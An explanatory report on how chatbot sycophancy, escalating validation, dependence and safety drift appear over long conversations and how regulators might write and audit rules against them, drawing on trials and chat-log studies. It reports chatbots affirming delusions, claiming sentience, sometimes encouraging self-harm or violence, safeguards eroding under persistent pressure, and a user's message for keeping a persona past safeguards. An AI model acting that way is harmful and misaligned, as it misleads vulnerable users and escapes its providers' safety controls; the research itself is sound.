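# Writing and enforcing rules on chatbot behaviour that appears only over long conversations

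## Why can every reply pass a check while the conversation does harm?

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika for company, advice and emotional support as well as for work, and a single conversation can run to hundreds of messages. Researchers and companies mostly test the safety of these systems one reply at a time, which misses some harms. A user may come to depend on the chatbot, the chatbot's behaviour may change as the conversation grows, or it may agree more strongly with a mistaken belief with each turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply). A regulator who wants to forbid such patterns has to define them. An auditor then has to check whether the provider, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, has followed the rule.

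Suppose a man sleeps badly because of trouble at work, but he suspects the smart electricity meter on the other side of his bedroom wall. He asks a chatbot whether the meter could be the cause. The chatbot replies that research has found no such effect and suggests a sleep diary. A week later he reports five bad nights out of seven, and the chatbot praises his careful record. He moves his bed to the far wall and sleeps better, and the chatbot says he should keep it there if it helps. He asks how to weaken the meter's radio signal, and the chatbot correctly explains that distance and metal both do so. When he writes that his wife calls it all nonsense, the chatbot answers that a partner's dismissal hurts and that his exhaustion is real. Finally he asks for a letter demanding that the power company remove the meter because it has damaged his health. The chatbot drafts a well-organized letter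 that describes the diary and the moved bed.

A reviewer could defend any of these replies. The facts are right, the sympathy is ordinary, and people ask for help with complaint letters every day. But the chatbot gave the contrary evidence once, at the start, and didn't mention it again in its next five replies, as the man went from asking a question to having a dossier.

Part of the trouble is that the reviewer reads too little of the conversation. A reviewer who read the letter together with the five earlier turns might well fail it. Reading the earlier turns helps when one reply is bad in the light of its history. It helps less when the chatbot's agreement grows by steps too small to fail, when it makes the same harmless invitation to keep talking forty times, or when it never responds to an early warning sign. These are conversation-level properties, which can be judged only from several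 turns together. The ordered record of turns needed to judge them is called a trajectory. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from companion chatbots, which can sustain a personal relationship over repeated use. One supportive reply may be appropriate, they write, while a run of replies that encourages a user to withdraw from other people may strengthen an unhealthy reliance.

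### How earlier turns shape the next reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far, including the new message, and writes a reply that becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in its documentation page *Context windows*. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it writes, separate from its training data. In Anthropic's current models, it holds up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. In a long enough conversation, the model could therefore lose the one reply in which it told the man that research had found no effect, while still reading his later messages expressing certainty.

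Persistent memory carries information across conversations. According to OpenAI's announcement *Dreaming*, users could ask ChatGPT to remember a fact from April 2024. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats without being asked, and OpenAI rebuilt the memory system around that process in 2026. A suspicion that the man voiced in March may shape a reply in June, even if he never mentions it in the June chat. An auditor who has only the June transcript would be missing part of what produced the reply.

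On one account, training pushes models to agree with users, whether or not the users' beliefs are true. Human raters compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that this rewards whatever pleases the user at the next turn, and that small nudges can add up to harm that a test of a single session will tend to miss. They also describe how emotional support turns into endorsement when a frightened user takes a reply meant as comfort as evidence that the fear is justified. Measurements support the claim that models flatter users, but for the spirals that last days or weeks, Anderson and colleagues rely largely on press accounts.

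Drift is a change, in any direction, in a chatbot's behaviour as a conversation gets longer. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising users even when this sacrifices accuracy or their interests. Escalating validation is sycophancy that grows over the turns, as when a chatbot first entertains a false belief and later affirms it. Dependence is a user's reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other people, sleep or the user's own judgement.

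### Conduct, use and consequences

What the chatbot does, how much a person uses it, and what happens to that person can vary independently, though they are easy to confuse. The man with the meter sent six messages, so a limit on hours would not have affected him. Someone else may talk to a companion chatbot every evening without being harmed.

In a study of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, Nguyen and colleagues also coded how people relied on the chatbot separately from what happened as a result. They define overreliance as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. They found behaviours relevant to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%, and they treat neither as proof of the other. Some of those behaviours are mild (the most common was sharing one's private life), so the 63.2%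 figure is not an estimate of how many users are in trouble.

Definitions of dependence vary in ways that would matter in a statute. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, defines dependence by what became secondary to chatbot use. One user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a more clinical definition of emotional dependence, which involves intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and persistent negative feelings. A teenager who skips homework to chat could meet the first definition and fall well short of the second.

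The distinction between a chatbot's conduct and its effects on the person also matters for enforcement. A provider shapes the conduct directly and can measure hours of use from its own logs, but most of the effects occur outside the chat.

### What a low failure rate per reply hides

Suppose an auditor finds that 0.5% of a chatbot's replies break some requirement. That sounds tolerable. Suppose also that failures are independent, meaning that one failing reply makes the next no more and no less likely to fail. A reply passes with probability 0.995, and all the replies in a conversation of *t* turns pass with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself *t* times. So the share of conversations with at least one failure is

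1 − 0.995^*t*

For ten turns that gives about 5%, and for 100 turns about 39%. Among conversations of 139 turns or more, more than half contain a failure. A regulator who wanted no more than 1% of 100-turn conversations to contain a failure would have to require a failure rate of about one in 10,000 replies.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula for models that carry out long tasks, but they call the independence assumption illustrative. In their experiments, earlier errors could make later ones more likely. When models kept a running sum over many turns, the more errors the team planted in the record of earlier answers, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Recent models that reason step by step before answering did not show this effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that among AI agents that call software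 tools, a departure from the standard sequence of calls is associated with a 22.7-point rise in departures at the next call. These results show that failures can depend on one another, but sums and tool calls are very different from companionship, so the results are little help in estimating how strong that dependence is in ordinary chat.

Logs of real conversations provide more direct evidence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. User behaviour also clusters, with five conversations in Nguyen and colleagues' data containing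 60.7% of all the user messages they coded as overreliance.

The harm from a 0.5% failure rate depends on whether the failures cluster. Take 1,000 conversations of 100 turns each, with 500 failing replies among the 100,000. If the failures fall independently, about 394 conversations contain at least one, and most of those contain exactly one. If they come in runs of 50, only ten conversations contain any, but in those ten the chatbot breaks the requirement in half of its replies. Scattered failures are worse for a requirement where one lapse can be fatal, such as refusing instructions for suicide, but clustered failures are probably more worrying for escalating validation. An auditor who samples single replies will find it hard to tell the two patterns apart, because the rate per reply is the same. The 39% assumes independent failures, so it illustrates scale and should not go into a rule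 as a forecast.

The same facts also yield very different percentages depending on whether one counts messages, conversations or users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among 0.15% of users active in a given week but in only 0.03% of messages. Nguyen and colleagues found their overreliance behaviours in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of user messages. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour, reports that the best model tested on multi-turn conversations failed 20.1% of checks but failed at least one check in 39% of conversations (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). A legal limit of "1%" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies replies, conversations or users.

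Harmful conversations usually include some replies that are at fault on their own. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot messages in their logs. One marker, restating what the user has just said, would pass almost any check. Another, telling users that they or their ideas have grand significance, appeared in 37.5% of chatbot messages, and a good check on single replies ought to catch much of that. The percentages do not carry over to chatbot users in general, because the logs came from 19 people who came forward after being hurt. A language model also did most of the coding, in moderate agreement with human readers. Still, the results suggest that better checks on single replies would have flagged trouble in some of the worst known cases. The meter conversation, where every reply passes, is the hard case for a regulator, but it may not be typical.

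### The argument for judging whole dialogues

Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, make the fullest case for changing what evaluators score. Most of them are psychiatrists or researchers at King's College London, and they start from patients and reported cases. A minority of users seem to drift towards delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks. They can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing focus on the chatbot, even if it writes nothing overtly unsafe. Most evaluations grade an end point, often the last message of a short script. Morrin and colleagues cite work in which relational behaviours, such as empathy and talk of a relationship, usually first appeared after the second turn and then increased rapidly. A single grade at the end would miss where that began. They draw a comparison with medical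 training, in which examiners watch a doctor's whole interview with an actor instead of grading one scripted line.

They want evaluators to assess the whole conversation, to report turn by turn when the chatbot confirms a delusion and when it steps in, and to calibrate short tests against long ones. Newer tests tend to use five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. They would keep checks on single replies for acute hazards, such as instructions for tying a noose, which can be judged harmful without the rest of the conversation.

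The article by Morrin and colleagues is a viewpoint, and it does not show that scores for whole dialogues predict harm better than scores for single replies. They propose to test this by collecting transcripts with consent and linking them to health records.

Morrin and colleagues warn that their own proposal is limited because nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write similar words when one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to correction. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and a patient whose thoughts seem detached from reality may be no danger to anyone. Morrin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, and to track their sleep that night.

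A regulator can tell from a transcript whether the chatbot ever returned to the evidence about electricity meters, but not whether the man is deluded, dependent or just stubborn. A rule about the chatbot's conduct can therefore often be enforced from the transcript alone, while a rule that depends on the user's state of mind needs other evidence.

### Four kinds of rule

A limit on use restricts or interrupts a person's time with the chatbot, for instance through a daily cap. A rule on conduct states what the chatbot must or must not do, for example that it must repeat the contrary evidence when a user returns to a false belief. A rule on outcomes sets a result, such as a maximum share of users whose answers to a named questionnaire show dependence, and lets the provider decide how to meet it. A duty on internal process requires the provider to look for harms from long conversations, plan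 against them, monitor the results and keep records that an auditor can inspect.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour duties on process for AI in general. They argue that a regulator who prescribes actions or outcomes has to know in advance which ones are right, and that AI is too varied and changes too fast for that. They make an exception for well-specified risks. If a user asks a chatbot for instructions for self-harm, a rule might require it to give crisis hotline information, because anyone can recognise that request from a single message. Escalating validation can't be recognised that way, so by their reasoning the provider would have to manage it through its internal process until someone can describe the pattern precisely enough to prohibit it.

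## What happens to people who use a chatbot for weeks or months?

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the October 2025 revision of the paper, they report no significant effect from any assigned condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

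The result about heavy use is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assigned participants to voice or text, so those groups should have been alike in other ways, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone who talked for an hour a day may have been lonely already, or may have gone through a breakup in the second week that made her both lonelier and more talkative. Researchers can adjust for her initial loneliness, but not for the breakup. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether four weeks with it left people lonelier than four weeks without it.

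A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed 31,857 conversations from the trial alongside data from ChatGPT's ordinary users. In both sets of data, comparatively heavy users (the top tenth, for example) showed more markers of emotional dependence and felt they socialised less. The top tenth is only a convenient grouping, though a lawmaker could easily mistake it for the level of use at which harm begins. Harm might begin well below or well above it, or at no particular level.

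### Loneliness as a cause of chatbot use

A single survey that links chatbot use to loneliness can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or loneliness leads them to use chatbots (reverse causation). Following the same people over time helps a little, because researchers can see which changed first. The psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year, and according to 404 Media, people who reported more chatbot use also reported more loneliness.

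In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. None of these directly predicted wellbeing a year later, after accounting for earlier wellbeing and later use. There was a tiny indirect link, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average). People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to be doing so a year later, and those using them intensively at that point reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person.

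Only 439 people, 37% of the original sample, answered the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using Character.AI. The team measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in that same survey, so the results don't show which changed first. A person who becomes depressed may see friends less and talk to a chatbot more as a result.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random, and blocked the sites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about four others. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who were still responding. The 14-day group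 also met more people in person, but the two groups did not differ in mood or general wellbeing.

Even this small effect is uncertain. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the 14-day group, who stood to earn much more for complying. Participants knew which group they were in, and the team recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Still, the study is better evidence about cause and effect than any of the surveys.

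This evidence is hard for a regulator to use, though. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some wrote that without it they had asked relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. If that is why participants felt less lonely, the chatbot's replies were not at fault. Even a good recipe from a chatbot removes a reason to call one's mother, and a rule on the chatbot's conduct would not restore that contact.

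### Benefits, and what they are compared with

De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, reached the opposite conclusion about companion chatbots. Every day for a week, one group talked to an AI companion while another only reported how lonely they felt. The companion group became less lonely, but 23% of them dropped out, compared with 14% of the other group. The daily task took about 20 minutes with the companion and less than two minutes without, so this comparison can't show whether the benefit came from the companion or from spending 20 minutes on something absorbing.

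The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or, as a comparison, writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

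In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, but the trial was small. With 183 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects in this literature are half that size or less.

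The clearest benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth for treatment. Refractor describes a four-week trial of it in 106 people with diagnosed depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Moore and colleagues, who collected the chat logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots, report that symptoms in the trial fell significantly compared with a waiting list. A rule that treated weeks of emotional conversation as harmful in itself would also count Therabot as harmful.

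### When the chatbot seeks a relationship

All of these studies compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't, or let people choose how much to use one. A regulator of chatbot conduct needs to know what happens when the chatbot behaves differently. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it writes. Adding more of it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, confide in the user and show interest in the relationship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They built five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, ranging from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

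The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to talk to one of the versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. About 89% finished. A separate group of 1,506 people was assigned one conversation and a follow-up a month later, and 87% finished.

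People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, but the advantage shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Attachment grew, however. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those ratings were 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions than for the cold ones. The ratings rose over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, but mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People who had used relationship-seeking versions also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

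Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern known from addiction research, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. They found it in 23% of participants. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot made it more common, with one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold versions. The published figures imply rates of roughly 25% and 21%. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold version.

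Anyone using these numbers to draft a rule on dependence needs to be careful. The pattern is rising sadness at the end of conversations and falling enjoyment, which is much less serious than losing sleep or friends. About a fifth of the people with cold, formal chatbots showed it too. The team used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. On a two-sided test, the one-in-23 result would be right at the usual cut-off for significance.

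After a month, Kirk and colleagues found no detectable difference in health between the relationship-seeking and cold groups. They compared the groups on two scores, which combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which makes a sizeable average effect within four weeks very unlikely. People who discussed emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that discussing policy helped and discussing emotional matters had no effect, but the team didn't assign people to that group at random.

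Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. It made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points out of 100. The trial gives legislators little evidence that persistent memory creates dependence, at least over one month and with the kind of memory the team built.

### Flattering advice, once and for three weeks

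A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can change what people intend to do. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict became less willing to repair it. They trusted the model more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. The "dependence" in the title is based on trust and the intention to return after one conversation, so the experiments don't show whether anyone later finds the chatbot hard to give up.

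A single-exposure experiment can't show whether the effect would add up, level off or fade between visits over many conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Participants had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or had no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where agreement could do some harm. About 16% of the people assigned a chatbot did not finish all the sessions, and 10% of those without one dropped out.

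People who used the sycophantic model came closer than the neutral group to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. The team had named four main outcomes in advance, and of these only the preference for the chatbot changed. People did not feel less understood by others, become less intellectually humble or rate themselves significantly higher. They also did not spend less time with other people.

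The preference for the chatbot appeared early and then held steady. Most ratings of the individual conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept growing, even though the software wiped the history after each conversation. The effect mostly levelled off over the three weeks, which is some evidence against the worry that the harm from each conversation adds up.

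Even an effect that levels off will reach more people if they keep coming back to the chatbot that produces it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood, although they didn't find its advice more useful. If a rule required providers to offer a choice of styles, many users would probably end up with the flattering one.

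The two teams' results are not fully consistent. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less, compared with a neutral conversation. One possible explanation, which nobody has confirmed, is that the harm Cheng and colleagues found came partly from the lack of a second point of view, which a neutral model may not provide either. If so, a ban on flattery would address only part of the problem, and a regulator would do better to require the chatbot to raise the other person's side.

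### The chat logs of people who were harmed

Trials that closely watch paid volunteers for a few weeks are unlikely to include the kind of disasters that made legislators take an interest, but the logs that Moore and colleagues collected do. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the team advertised for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, which supports such people, and some from people whom journalists had interviewed. One of the 19 people whose logs they collected died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

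The team began with 53 possible message features and reduced them to 28 they could define clearly. Some apply to the user's messages, such as delusional thinking or suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot's, such as flattery or claims to be sentient. A language model labelled the messages. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the researchers' labels about as closely as the researchers' labels matched one another.

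Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Conversations ran much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often responded by acknowledging the users' feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user got a chatbot to write a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. An auditor who checked only the product's own memory would have missed that this message carried the relationship between conversations.

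The team relied on people who came forward after being hurt and excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so all 19 users were certain to show delusional thinking. Estimating how often this happens among users in general would require knowing how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm, and only the providers have data on that scale.

The logs can't establish causes either, because they have no comparison group. Moore and colleagues say that romantic talk and claims of sentience could promote excessive use or result from it. Their coding can also miss slow change, because the language model was given only the three messages before the one it was scoring.

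Some of the same researchers nevertheless recommend firm rules in Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*. They ask policymakers to ensure that chatbots form no romantic or platonic relationships with users and affirm that they are not sentient. The sentience rule is easy to meet and addresses a problem that recurred in the worst cases. A ban on platonic relationships would outlaw most companion chatbots, and 19 selected logs are weak evidence for one when the trials find no average harm to wellbeing.

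### What a rule could rest on

These studies don't give legislators who want to cap daily use a number of minutes at which harm begins. None of the teams assigned people to different amounts of daily use, so the link between heavy use and poor outcomes remains a correlation. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had spent more time on AI each day gained no more from giving it up, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. This suggests that how long someone has been using a chatbot matters more than their daily hours, but the team didn't assign account age at random either. A two-hour daily limit might still be sensible, but lawmakers would have to defend it as a precaution.

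In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's attachment to a chatbot and their wish for its future companionship varied with how affectionately it behaved. Both peaked at a moderate setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where people found the chatbot off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about +0.28, not far below the peak. A rule against extreme displays of affection would therefore mostly catch chatbots that people already dislike. The trial results come from one model and one month, and the effect changes too gradually to suggest where a legal limit should go.

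The trials have not identified a vulnerable group either. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy did not have more effect on people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues likewise concluded that anyone can be susceptible. These findings concern small shifts in attitude among adults, and they don't show that everyone is equally at risk of psychosis or suicidal crisis. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 1,000, the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues would have contained about two cases, spread over five versions of the model. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but that count doesn't show who was most at risk beforehand. Anyone writing a rule to protect only users whom the provider classes as vulnerable would have very little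 evidence from the trials for defining that class.

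## Do chatbots behave differently as a conversation grows longer?

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answthat the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened or after how many messages.

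A chatbot's safety record can get worse over a conversation without any drift, because the user may start asking for riskier things. Suppose a chatbot replies safely to 98% of mild messages and 80% of risky ones at every point in the conversation. If risky messages make up 10% of messages early on and 60% later, the share of safe replies drops from 96% to 87%. To detect drift, a researcher has to keep the user's message the same and change only what came before it, or at least measure separately how risky the user's messages are. Either drift or a riskier message could explain OpenAI's hotline example, since the company doesn't say whether the later message was riskier than the first.

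### Building on earlier replies

A model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so a wrong guess or a concession at turn 3 can affect what it writes at turn 4.

In the largest experiment on this question, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using 600 ordinary tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. They either gave a model the whole task at once or had a simulated user (a language model that plays a person) reveal it one piece per turn. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the task was spread over several turns. GPT-4.1, for example, dropped from 93 to 46 out of 100 on database queries. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so rewording the task to split it into pieces was not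 the main cause of the drop.

The models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with guesses, and then rely on those guesses even after the user had supplied the facts. Their best runs got only moderately worse, by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Models designed to reason before answering did no better. (Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that recent reasoning models coped well with errors planted in a running sum.)

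The length of the conversation made little difference, though. Laban and Hayashi split some of the tasks into two to eight pieces for two of the models, and both models became unreliable with as few as two pieces. This looks more like a sudden drop at the second turn than a gradual decline. Providers have since replaced all 15 models with newer ones. The experiment also measured whether models solved tasks, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how much a companion chatbot's conduct declines.

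The decline goes on for longer under persistent pressure. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user keep pressing three open models to fulfil harmful requests, while a separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies. Most of the fall came early. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on one request, the rate fell from 90% to 46% over the first six replies and to 28% over the next 45.

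Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages, which generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This is some evidence that the replies didn't worsen simply because the user asked for worse things, but it isn't conclusive, because a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim. Length, repetition and the model's earlier concessions also increased together, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline. They tested only two requests, both from a user set on getting harmful help, a very different case from a lonely person chatting every evening.

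### Approval and fading instructions

Training on human approval helps explain why models agree with users, but not why they would agree more at turn 50 than at turn 1. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each case, forum members had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. With no earlier conversation, the models found no fault with that person in 30% to 73% of replies.

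Earlier turns may add to this tendency by giving the model more of the user's opinions to agree with. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which models abandoned correct answers after a user asked only "Are you sure?", and others in which models agreed more often if the user stated a view at the start. All these experiments used finished models, so they can't show how much of the agreement came from approval training.

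Another proposed cause is that the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider places before the user's first message, may lose influence as thousands of words accumulate after it. The evidence for this is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. Laban and Hayashi found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and neglected the ones in the middle. If models treat safety information the same way, they are more likely to overlook a user's mention of suicide halfway through a long conversation than the provider's opening instructions.

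Repeating information helps somewhat. When the simulated user restated everything so far at each turn, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 65. A single recap at the end raised it to 77, compared with 93 when GPT-4o received the whole task at once. A provider might see a similar partial benefit from repeating its safety instructions during a conversation, but this experiment didn't include safety instructions.

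### Memory and agreement

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how persistent memory usually works. The software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user comes back, and inserts them into the model's input. A note may record what the user believes but leave out the chatbot's objection to it. *Recalling Too Well* tests three popular memory systems and concludes that they may increase sycophancy.

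Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then gave the models the same ten conflicts along with either a student's full chat history or a short memory profile distilled from it. Because the question stayed the same, users asking for something riskier couldn't explain a change in the answers. The table shows how often each model found no fault with the person in the wrong, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the model had the history or the profile.

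| Model | No earlier context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile increased agreement much more than the full history did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, providers could reduce the excess agreement by rewording the instruction, without removing memory.

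Long texts unrelated to the user also increased agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so length alone seems to affect some models. The Llama figure is less certain because the model produced gibberish with more than half of the unrelated texts, and the team excluded those cases.

The students also rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Chat history made the explanations match more closely only when the model could infer the student's politics from it. In those cases, the ratings rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

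*PersistBench* (2026) measured sycophancy with and without memory across five models and 200 test cases. Switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy, but about 30% of replies still failed. The judge model (a language model that scores replies against written criteria) had access to the stored memories even when the tested model did not. It may therefore have marked some replies as sycophantic when they agreed with a stored belief only by chance, which would make the effect of memory look smaller than it is.

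These results are compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes for users. That trial measured outcomes such as users' attachment to the chatbot, while these experiments measured how much the chatbot agreed with users.

Memory can also help a chatbot recognize danger from signs in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about such signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A rule that restricted memory to limit sycophancy could also remove this protection, unless it treated the two uses separately.

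### The assistant direction inside a model

All of these experiments judged what the model wrote, whereas Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the model's internal calculations. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same questions while playing each of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the numbers each model computed as it answered. They averaged those numbers for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour and subtracted the average for the characters. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

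The team then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems, as if with a therapist, or questioned the model about its own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever of three language models played the user.

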